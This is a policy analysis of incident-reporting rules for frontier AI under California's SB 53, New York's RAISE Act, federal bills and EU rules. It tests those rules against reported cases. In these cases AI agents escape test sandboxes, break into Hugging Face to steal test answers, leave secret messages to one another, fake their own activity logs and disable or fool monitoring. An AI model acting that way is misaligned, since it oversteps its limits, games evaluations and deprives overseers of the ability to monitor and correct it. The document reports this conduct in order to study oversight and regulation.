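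The wording on catastrophic harm is somewhat ambiguous. Suppose a frontier model helps a terrorist make enough nerve agent to kill 500 people, but the police evacuate the building and only five die. A state lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk existed and that five deaths resulted from it. The more natural reading, which Arnold and Llerena adopt, is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm exceeds the statutory threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

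Arnold and Llerena object that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, officials learn nothing that they and the public don't already know. This is a fair criticism of the catastrophic-harm rule, since officials would hear about 51 deaths without a company report. It is less convincing for weight theft and loss of control, where a single injury might never reach the news, or the coverage might not mention AI.

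Deception of the developer is the only kind of critical safety incident that doesn't require harm, so it is the only one that could give the state an early warning. It also has the most conditions. The model must deceive its own developer, so lying to a customer or fooling another company's security system isn't enough. The model must also use the deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and the deception must demonstrate increased catastrophic risk.

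The exclusion for evaluations is sensible because developers run tests that tempt a model to deceive them, and having to report every positive result would give them a reason to run fewer. But it can be hard to decide what counts as part of a test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test in which a researcher asked a preliminary version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a closed-off system and send a message back. The model did so, but it also built a route to the wider internet, which the researcher had not set out to elicit. If it had used deception to take those extra steps, Anthropic would have had to decide whether they were still part of the evaluation.

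All four kinds of critical safety incident involve frontier models. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with other foundation models but doesn't require it. If a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations got out of its developer's control and injured someone, the developer wouldn't have to report it.

### Deadlines and what starts the clock

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, according to the reporting section of SB 53 on Counsel Stack. New York allows 72 hours, and the period can start earlier. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours.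 In November 2026, an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended cutting California's 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reported.

The starting point of a reporting period can matter as much as its length. Suppose a developer's staff notice on 1 March that a model has switched off part of its monitoring. By 10 March they have good evidence that it did so by feeding the monitor false information, and that the risk of a catastrophe is higher than they had thought. A senior committee confirms this on 25 March.

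In New York the reporting period starts on 10 March at the latest, so the report is due by 13 March. In California the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee confirmed it, which would make the report due on 9 April. SB 53 doesn't define discovery, so the state could reply that the company discovered the incident on 10 March and owed its report by 25 March. The difference matters most for deception, because a company can still be debating whether a model's behaviour amounts to deception long after it has the facts.

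California and New York also require a developer to disclose a critical safety incident to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning that it could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment. This duty applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. If the developer in the earlier example learned in October that the foreign service was about to attack a hospital with the stolen weights, nobody would yet have been hurt, so the theft would not count under SB 53 and the 24-hour duty would not apply. It would apply once the first patient had died and others were still in danger. Most companies would presumably call the police before then anyway.

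### What a report contains

California's Office of Emergency Services asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The last item shows that the law covers unreleased models. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the Office is only required to review those from developers.

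The requirement to give reasons may discourage companies from reporting doubtful cases. A company could file a short confidential report to be safe, but for a deception incident it would have to state that its model had demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Few legal departments would willingly say this about a model the company hopes to sell.

Developers may eventually be able to report to the federal government instead. SB 53 lets the Office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the federal standard then satisfies the state duty by complying with that standard, even if it does not require reports to California. New York has a similar option but requires the developer to give the state regulator copies of its federal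 reports.

### The Hugging Face breach

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California's reporting duty was in force but New York's was not. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no general internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software for the sandbox, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

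Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were its own. Arnold and Llerena analysed the case within weeks and concluded that the breach might satisfy one or more parts of the definition, but that it was far from clear it satisfied all of them.

They take it for granted that the models were frontier models, which seems likely for the company's strongest systems.

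The three kinds of critical safety incident that require harm are easy to rule out, which leaves only deception of the developer. OpenAI had lost control of its models in any ordinary sense, but nobody has reported a death or bodily injury. The attack included two kinds of conduct from the definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, but the known financial harm was limited, so no catastrophic risk had materialised.

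Arnold and Llerena think the models may have deceived OpenAI, because the models tried to pass its test with stolen answers after getting around its restrictions. Arnold and Llerena also give the opposite reading, that the models were just using every available means to finish the task. When they wrote, public accounts didn't show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

A strict reader could also argue that breaking out through a software flaw is closer to picking a lock than to lying. The models also deceived Hugging Face by using stolen credentials, but the statute covers only deception of the developer.

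Better evidence came in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published an investigation of the attack. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers rely on such logs to see what their agents have done, so faking them looks like a deceptive technique aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. Arnold and Llerena would probably have been less doubtful about deception if they had known this. However, the investigation covered only 18 days, and the researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been.

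California's SB 53 excludes an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers to a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls. That is narrower than KQED's description, which was that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws inside a sandbox it had built to contain them.

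The best argument for KQED's reading is that OpenAI should have expected some attempt to get past its controls, because it had asked the models to hack and removed the filters that would have stopped them. But a test can make behaviour more likely without being designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this part of the definition is arguably met because, as far as they knew, the evaluation was not meant to involve an attack on a real company.

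KQED also wrote that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but that description omits the deception rule. The evaluation exclusion appears only in that rule. If a model had escaped from a hacking test and injured someone, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control, whatever the test was for.

Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is that the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Autonomous hacking makes a model's actions potentially more serious, they write, but so do most improvements in capability. An attack with limited financial harm and no injuries also falls far short of the mass casualties or enormous losses in the statute.

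The state could reasonably answer that a catastrophic risk is by definition something that has not happened yet, so the lack of injuries in July doesn't settle whether the danger had grown. The models had shown that they could leave a sandbox, attack a stranger's servers and falsify records of what they were doing, and the next target could be a hospital or a power company.

SB 53 also doesn't specify the baseline from which the risk must have "materially increased". If the baseline is OpenAI's own estimate before the test, a breakout that surprised the company seems to qualify. If it is the danger from other advanced models, OpenAI could argue that its competitors' models do similar things.

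Arnold and Llerena's conclusion still seems right, although the faked logs make the case for reporting stronger than it was in July. The conditions are also harder to satisfy together than separately. Suppose a company's lawyer puts the chance that a court would find deception at 60%, the chance that the evaluation exclusion doesn't apply at 80%, and the chance that the court would find increased risk at 40%. If these are independent, the chance that the company had to report is

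0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.19

or about one in five, even though two of the three conditions probably hold.

Arnold and Llerena call this arrangement backwards. It usually takes an investigation to determine whether a model deceived its developer or how much more dangerous it has become. Incident reports are supposed to give officials the information to start an investigation, but under SB 53 the developer has to determine these things before it owes a report.

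OpenAI had discovered the breach by 21 July, so if it was reportable, the report was due by 5 August, or possibly sooner. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, and the state later alleged that the company had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. Signs that OpenAI missed wouldn't start California's reporting period, because the company hadn't discovered an incident, but New York's might start once the company had enough facts for a reasonable belief that one had occurred, even if no one there had drawn that conclusion.

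### How the Office of Emergency Services reads the law

The Office took a firmer position than Arnold and Llerena. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

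The spokesperson's statement is correct but doesn't settle the Hugging Face case. SB 53 rightly wouldn't cover criminals stealing a frontier developer's payroll records. The Hugging Face attack was different because the developer's own models carried it out and may have deceived the developer in the process. Snow also spoke before METR published its evidence about the faked logs, so his conclusion may have rested on weaker evidence of deception than is now available.

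Cal OES has published little that would help a developer decide a similar case. Its reporting page says that developers and the public can submit incident reports through a secure portal and refers readers to the text of the law, but it gives no examples of qualifying incidents and no criteria for deception or increased risk. Even detailed guidance might not bind a court, because SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES the broad rulemaking power that New York's regulator has, as DWT notes.

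At the same hearing Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily check, since the reports are confidential. The Office must begin producing yearly reports on 1 January 2027, but their information will be anonymised and aggregated, so they won't show which companies filed.

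There are reasons to keep the definition narrow. Agents misbehave often, and a small state office that received reports of every sandbox escape and tampered log could miss the few that mattered. Developers also need to be able to tell a software bug from an incident they must report, in New York within three days. But a narrow definition can still be unclear. An injury is fairly easy to recognise, while "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased catastrophic risk" are hard to apply even to a well-documented case.

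### Anthropic, Medicare and the disabled monitors

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the breaches went back to April and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic mentioned no injuries in its disclosure, and the damage to 15 systems is unlikely to reach $1 billion.

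Deception is harder to find in the Anthropic incidents than in the Hugging Face case. If Anthropic's own mistake gave the models access to outside systems, the models had no barrier to get past and no need to deceive anyone. The evaluation exclusion probably wouldn't apply, since Anthropic was testing hacking ability, but that doesn't matter if the models never deceived their developer. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the incidents, which seems correct on these facts.

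In the case involving the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI models accessed non-public data on government websites in June 2026, according to allegations summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A privacy breach is not a bodily injury, and it would be hard to value the data as a billion dollars of lost property. Deception is therefore the only category under which OpenAI would have had to report the case, but the published allegations about Australia concern a third party's data and include no claim that the models misled OpenAI.

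The result is odd when the exposed records are sensitive. A model that escaped control and read a million people's medical files would not trigger a report, but one that escaped and altered a single file would trigger one if the patient then received the wrong treatment and was hurt.

A less famous episode may come closer to the deception rule than any of these. In October OpenAI reported that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the state's account in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Because OpenAI had deployed these agents for internal work, the evaluation exclusion would probably not apply, and disabling a monitor plainly subverts monitoring. Whether the law required a report would then depend on how the agents did it. Sending false signals to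 the monitor would count as a deceptive technique, but openly switching it off might not. The state would also have to show increased catastrophic risk, perhaps by arguing that losing monitoring greatly increases the danger when a company relies on it to contain its strongest models.

### The Attorney General's suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

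The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code and section 3494 of the Civil Code. It does not cite SB 53. Section 17200, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 concerns public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and IBTimes UK describe the same two claims.

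SB 53 could still be relevant, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the complaint's introduction doesn't mention SB 53. In it, Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight while it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

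This approach avoids the disputes over the incident definition because Bonta doesn't need to prove that anyone was injured, that the models deceived OpenAI, or that the risk of catastrophe increased. It may also avoid the problem of OpenAI having two safety documents. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. If that document is only voluntary under SB 53, failing to follow it may not break that law, but a public promise can still be misleading if the company doesn't keep it.

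The drawback is the size of the penalties. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court treated 80 such events as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than half of one maximum penalty under SB 53. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled, and reach a far larger sum. The other remedies may matter more anyway. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

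IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI itself reported the 80 events, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Still, the number gives a rough idea of how many events the injury condition excludes. A rule covering every loss of control of a frontier model could have produced dozens of reports from one company. Under SB 53, the company must report the same events only if someone was hurt or they met the conditions for catastrophic harm or deception.

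OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta disputes OpenAI's account of its openness. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An incident report under SB 53 would have contained much less than he requested, but the state would have received it without a subpoena, within 15 days of OpenAI discovering the incident.

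## Incident definitions that do not require harm

Under the three state laws' shared definition, a developer does not have to report stolen weights or an escaped agent until someone is injured. Other definitions would require earlier reports, including one that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 and the state replaced with California's nine months later.

### New York's 2025 definition

New York's original bill used the term "safety incident". The New York State Senate's print of 3 June 2025 lists four kinds:

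- a frontier model acts on its own "other than at the request of a user";
- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to the weights, or the weights escape or leak by accident;
- technical or administrative controls suffer a "critical failure";
- someone uses a frontier model without authorisation.

An event of any kind counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm was New York's earlier counterpart to catastrophic risk. The legislature passed a slightly later version of the bill on 12 June, according to the bill-tracking site Open States. That version also covered any known case of critical harm, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025).

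This text would have handled the earlier example of a foreign intelligence service stealing weights much better than current law does. The developer would have had 72 hours after learning of the theft to report it, provided the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, as theft by a hostile state very probably would.

The Hugging Face breach also fits the 2025 text more easily. The agents did something nobody had asked for, and the sandbox failed. The 2025 text doesn't mention deception and has no exclusion for evaluations, so OpenAI would not have had to decide whether the models had deceived it. Only the increased-risk condition would have been in doubt, and the 2025 text leaves out the word "materially". In the earlier example, a lawyer put the chance of meeting all three of California's doubtful conditions at 19%. If only the increased-risk condition were left, at 40%, the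 chance that the company had to report would roughly double.

The 2025 text applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The amended law requires every frontier developer to report, but on fewer events. New York also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million, where the limit used to be $10 million, and the limit for repeat violations is $3 million instead of $30 million.

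### Three federal texts

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require death, injury or property loss, but it leaves out deception of the developer. An agent that finishes its assigned work while feeding false information to its monitor is arguably still under control, so the developer might not have to report it.

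The draft would also exempt developers with gross revenue of $50 million or less from every frontier duty, including incident reporting. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion but had no revenue would not have to report even the theft of its model weights.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's frontier provisions into a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats California's four kinds of critical safety incident but removes the injury condition from two of them, so a developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model. The bill restores deception as a reportable incident, but the deception must still demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception, the only kind of incident that needs no harm in California, would therefore become one of the hardest to establish under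 the federal bill.

Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learn enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could choose to receive them too. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million. Unlike the main penalties in SB 53, this one would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The bill would also displace state rules on incident reporting, so its definition would replace California's.

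In June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Incident Reporting Act, a separate bill that deals only with incidents. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, these include unauthorised access to weights, incidents involving chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats, and models "attempting to evade human oversight". This is one of the widest definitions, because "attempting" would cover an escape that the developer blocked. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. Moran thinks a bill on reporting alone is more likely to pass than a broad one.

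Congress has enacted none of these bills. Any that it has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The European deadlines

The EU already requires serious incidents to be reported to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

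The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, replaces "undue delay" with fixed periods. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category includes the copying of model weights out of the company, whether by a thief or by the model itself, even if no one is hurt. The periods start when the company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved.

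| Text and status | Events covered | Harm required? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 text (replaced in March 2026) | Unrequested autonomous behaviour; theft, leak or escape of weights; critical failure of controls; unauthorised use | No, but evidence of increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services; the Attorney General too in the version passed |
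| Great American AI Act (discussion draft, June 2026) | Similar to California's list, without deception | No | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (introduced June 2026, not enacted) | Attempts to evade oversight or safeguards; access to weights; chemical, biological, nuclear, cyber and other public threats | No | 7 days | Commerce Department, then Congress in the gravest cases |
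| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026, not enacted) | Access to weights; loss of control; deception of the developer; catastrophic harm | Only for catastrophic harm; deception must show increased catastrophic risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Under Secretary of Commerce; police or similar agency for the 24-hour report |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force; Code voluntary) | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Yes, except for cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office |

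The second recipient in New York's row comes from TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

### An agent that leaves for a minute

When an incident definition does not require harm, its other terms matter more in deciding what must be reported. Suppose a developer tests a frontier model in a sandbox. The model finds a badly configured network rule, connects to an outside server for sixty seconds, sends nothing, and resumes its task. An engineer notices the connection in the logs a week later.

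The developer does not have to report the incident under current state law, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive anyone. It probably does not have to report under the European definition either, because a connection that carried no data is unlikely to count as a serious breach.

New York's 2025 text is harder to apply. Nobody asked the agent to leave, so its behaviour matches the first kind of safety incident. The company could argue that a minute of silence is no evidence of increased risk. A state lawyer could reply that the minute proved the agent could get out, which matters if a more dangerous model is due to run in the same sandbox next month.

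Under the FRONTIER Act, whether the developer must report the incident depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. On a broad reading, the developer lost control as soon as the agent crossed a boundary the developer had set, and the report is due within 72 hours of the engineer's discovery. On a narrow reading, a developer loses control only when it can no longer stop or direct the model, and here it could have switched the agent off at any time. The narrow reading has some support in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to a model "evading control". Courts often assume that different words have different meanings, so the agent may have evaded control without the developer losing it.

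Section 3 of the bill requires the Under Secretary to write criteria for when a change to a model or a framework is significant, but does not require a definition of loss of control. Under Moran's bill, the agent's purpose would matter. Probing the network for an exit would be an attempt to evade, but coming across the open rule while fetching a software package would not.

Arnold and Llerena doubt that incident rules should depend so heavily on terms like these. They treat loss of control and deception as good reasons to require a report but don't want either to be a necessary condition. They also relay questions from the researcher Stephen Casper, one of which could help define loss of control: how much time and effort did it take to stop the harm or regain control? The sixty-second exit is trivial by that measure, because the agent came back by itself. But the developer didn't know that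 the agent had gone, so it could not have regained control if the agent had stayed out. A definition based on effort would also need to test how long the event went unnoticed.

"Unauthorized access" to weights can also produce odd results as a reporting trigger, though it seems easier to apply. If a contractor's permission expires on Friday and her automated job loads the weights on Saturday, the FRONTIER Act would require a report, although the same access would have been legal a day earlier. The bill also covers unauthorised modification. If a developer released a model's weights for anyone to download under a licence that forbids removing its safeguards, each user who removed them would arguably have modified the weights without authorisation, and the developer would have to report every case it found.

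It would be simpler to ask whether the model, or a person without permission, reached a system or a set of weights that the developer meant to keep closed to them. An engineer can answer that from logs without judging the agent's motives. The sixty-second exit and the contractor's job would both count, so it is fair to ask how many reports this definition would produce.

### Proposals to amend California's law

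On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. The request came a month after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that bypass their developer's own security.

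The proposal would fix one weakness of SB 53, under which a company that monitors its models poorly discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. Required monitoring would give every covered developer a similar chance of noticing an escape, but it would not by itself change which events a developer must report. If the monitoring rule had been in force in July, OpenAI might have caught the agents sooner, but the Office of Emergency Services would still have judged the attack below the threshold.

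The main objection is cost. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared. Kimura argued that new staff, technology and review committees would slow down younger companies and build a "moat" around established ones, though he accepted that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI made a similar case to Newsom in 2025, saying that early-stage teams often cannot absorb the compliance costs that large firms can. The objection is weak if the monitoring duty applies only above $500 million in revenue, as the framework duty does. It is stronger if the legislature extends the duty to every frontier developer, since OpenAI estimates the extra computing cost of its monitoring at about 20%.

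The second proposal comes from California's Government Operations Agency, whose November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline. Four outside experts advised the agency, which also consulted the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) justifies the changes by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models left test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

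The shorter deadline would help less than it appears to if it still ran from the same event. In the earlier example, a senior committee took until 25 March to confirm a deception. A 48-hour deadline running from that confirmation would make the report due on 27 March instead of 9 April. New York's 72-hour deadline, which runs from a reasonable belief, would make it due two weeks earlier, by 13 March.

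The recommendations have no legal force, so legislators would have to write the new definition. According to CalMatters, they can propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting" into law.

### The risk of too many reports

A definition that covers the sixty-second exit will also cover many other harmless events. If ten developers each filed 80 reports a year, a figure taken from the losses of control alleged in the suit against OpenAI, the state would receive 800 a year, or about 15 a week. At two hours per report, one analyst could review them all in 31 hours a week. If agents became ten times as common and misbehaved at the same rate, the state would need about eight analysts.

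The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one. If 500 copies of an agent leave a sandbox through the same security flaw, the developer could file one report or 500. A legislature that removes the harm condition should also let developers group events with a common cause in one report.

The burden on companies is easier to dismiss. New York's 2025 text required slightly less than California's form does. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, described the task as writing two sentences. An engineer could do that in minutes, but a legal department will take longer when the answer could lead to a penalty of $1 million a day.

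A bigger danger is that companies will report too much to protect themselves, or stop looking for incidents. A cautious lawyer would report every odd network connection, and regulators would have to work through hundreds of reports of expired permissions before they reached a serious theft. A less scrupulous company could cut its monitoring so that it found less to report. OpenAI's proposal would help with the second problem, because companies would be legally required to monitor their models, but it would make over-reporting worse.

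The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* says California has to decide early how to sort incident information. Officials could sort reports quickly if each one stated whether the model reached a system outside the company, whether anyone copied weights, and whether the event was still going on. The sixty-second exit would get a "yes" only on the first point, and a stolen model would stand out at once.

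### Near misses in aviation

For half a century, aviation has collected reports of events that hurt nobody. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studies reporting in nine American industries where safety is critical, including nuclear power, medicine and rail. It defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have, and calls the second type a near miss. By that definition, the sixty-second exit might be a near miss, while the badly configured network rule on its own is only a hazard, a condition that could lead to an incident.

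Their main example of a good voluntary scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use to report mistakes and dangerous situations. They have filed more than two million reports since 1976, and in recent years roughly 100,000 a year, most of them about events in which nobody was hurt. Analysts read the reports, issue alerts about urgent hazards, and remove identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The recent yearly volume is more than ten times the 8,000 reports in the expanded example above, which suggests that a reporting system with enough trained staff can handle large numbers of reports.

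The comparison with aviation only partly supports wider reporting. The aviation scheme is voluntary, and its reporters are mostly individuals. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, handed the scheme to NASA, which cannot punish pilots or airlines. NASA can promise anonymity, and reporters get some protection from penalties, so a pilot has a reason to admit an error that nobody else noticed. A developer that reports to California under SB 53 gets confidentiality but no immunity, and its report may show that it broke its own framework.

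Wei and Heim explain that reporting can help people prevent future accidents or expose those responsible for past ones. Few systems do both, because the threat of a fine discourages the candour needed to prevent accidents. They suggest that governments with both aims may need more than one system. A state could keep a compulsory duty, backed by penalties, to report stolen weights and agents that enter other people's systems. It could send reports of milder incidents to an agency or university that cannot fine anyone.

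Wei and Heim also favour collecting reports from many parties, because no single party sees everything. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, disclosed it five days before OpenAI did. SB 53 lets the public file reports but does not require the state to read them, and the FRONTIER Act has the same gap. A duty to review reports from the owners of attacked systems would require few resources and would not depend on a developer's monitoring.

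### Lighter and aggregated reports

Arnold and Llerena think a wide definition of an incident is acceptable as long as the report requires little detail, and would keep narrower definitions for more demanding disclosures. A small group of severe incidents needs a fast response from the police or other officials. For many others, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, they would accept slower reporting so that staff can fix the problem first. If a full report would interfere with that work, the company could send a brief notice first and the details later. Companies could also combine and anonymise reports, and an agency with rulemaking power could stop requiring reports of some types of event once officials understood them well.

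Under such a system, the sixty-second exit would be counted in a quarterly table. A developer might report 14 exits from test environments, the longest lasting four hours, with two that reached another company's servers and none that the monitoring system missed. If the next table showed 60 exits, 20 of them missed, officials would know that something had changed, although no single event in either table would have justified an urgent report. Large developers already send California a summary of internal risk assessments every three months, so the counts could go in the same document.

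An official who sees only "14 exits" in an aggregated table cannot tell that one agent spent its four hours looking for a way into a hospital network. The state would need the power to demand the full record behind any line, which Arnold and Llerena support when they call for investigative powers. It could not use that power if it had agreed to accept anonymous reports, because it would not know which company to ask.

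The proposed test for inclusion also needs to be more precise. It would base reporting on information likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and safety failures. But whether behaviour is unexpected depends on what the observer already knows. A developer that had seen its agents leave sandboxes all year could honestly say it expected the latest exit, while officials who had never heard of the earlier ones would be surprised. The rule would work better if it depended on whether the developer had already reported that kind of event to the state.

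## Who may change the thresholds

The three state laws set their thresholds in the statutory text, so changing one normally takes a new act of the legislature. Each law also gives an official body a role in keeping it current. California's Department of Technology can only advise, and only about who is covered. New York's regulator can advise on the whole Act and write rules under it. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold itself.

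### California's yearly review

The Department of Technology mainly approves and oversees the state government's own IT projects. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must assess recent evidence and recommend to the legislature whether and how to update three definitions. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, each definition comes with a goal:

- "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development.
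- "Frontier developer" should apply to developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier.
- "Large frontier developer" should apply to well-resourced frontier developers.

The department must take five factors into account:

1. similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules on catastrophic risk;
2. the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
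3. whether developers can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that a definition will apply to them;
4. how complicated it is to decide whether a definition applies;
5. whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The first factor constrains the department more than the others do. If a federal law or regulation defines the same thing, the department "shall align" with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. For example, if Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^27 operations, the department would have to recommend 10^27 for California too, unless it could explain why the higher figure would defeat the law's purposes.

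The last three factors favour different measures. Training compute can be determined early and simply, but outsiders can rarely check a developer's total. An independent evaluator could test what a model can do, but the developer could not know the result before training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless expected the department to be free to recommend criteria based on capabilities. The easiest way to include capabilities while preserving early determination would be to keep the 10^26 threshold and add a capability test for models below it, so that developers of the largest models would still know their status in advance.

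The review could close some of the gaps in coverage. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion but has no revenue is "well-resourced", so the department could recommend adding a spending test to the revenue threshold. It could also settle how the law applies when one company modifies another's model. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that if the law counts the original developer's compute, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning the Chinese model Qwen. If the law doesn't count it, companies such as Cursor could deploy near-frontier models with little oversight. Lawfare suggests counting cumulative compute but narrowing the definition of a frontier developer.

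The department sends its recommendations to the legislature, and SB 53 doesn't require legislators to vote on them or reply. Lawfare overstates the department's power when it writes that the department "can update this definition". The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* doubts whether the department can persuade legislators.

The first report is due on 1 January 2027. As of 7 August 2026, the State of California's register of reports that agencies owe the legislature showed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Department of Technology accepted comments until 1 June 2026 through a form on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

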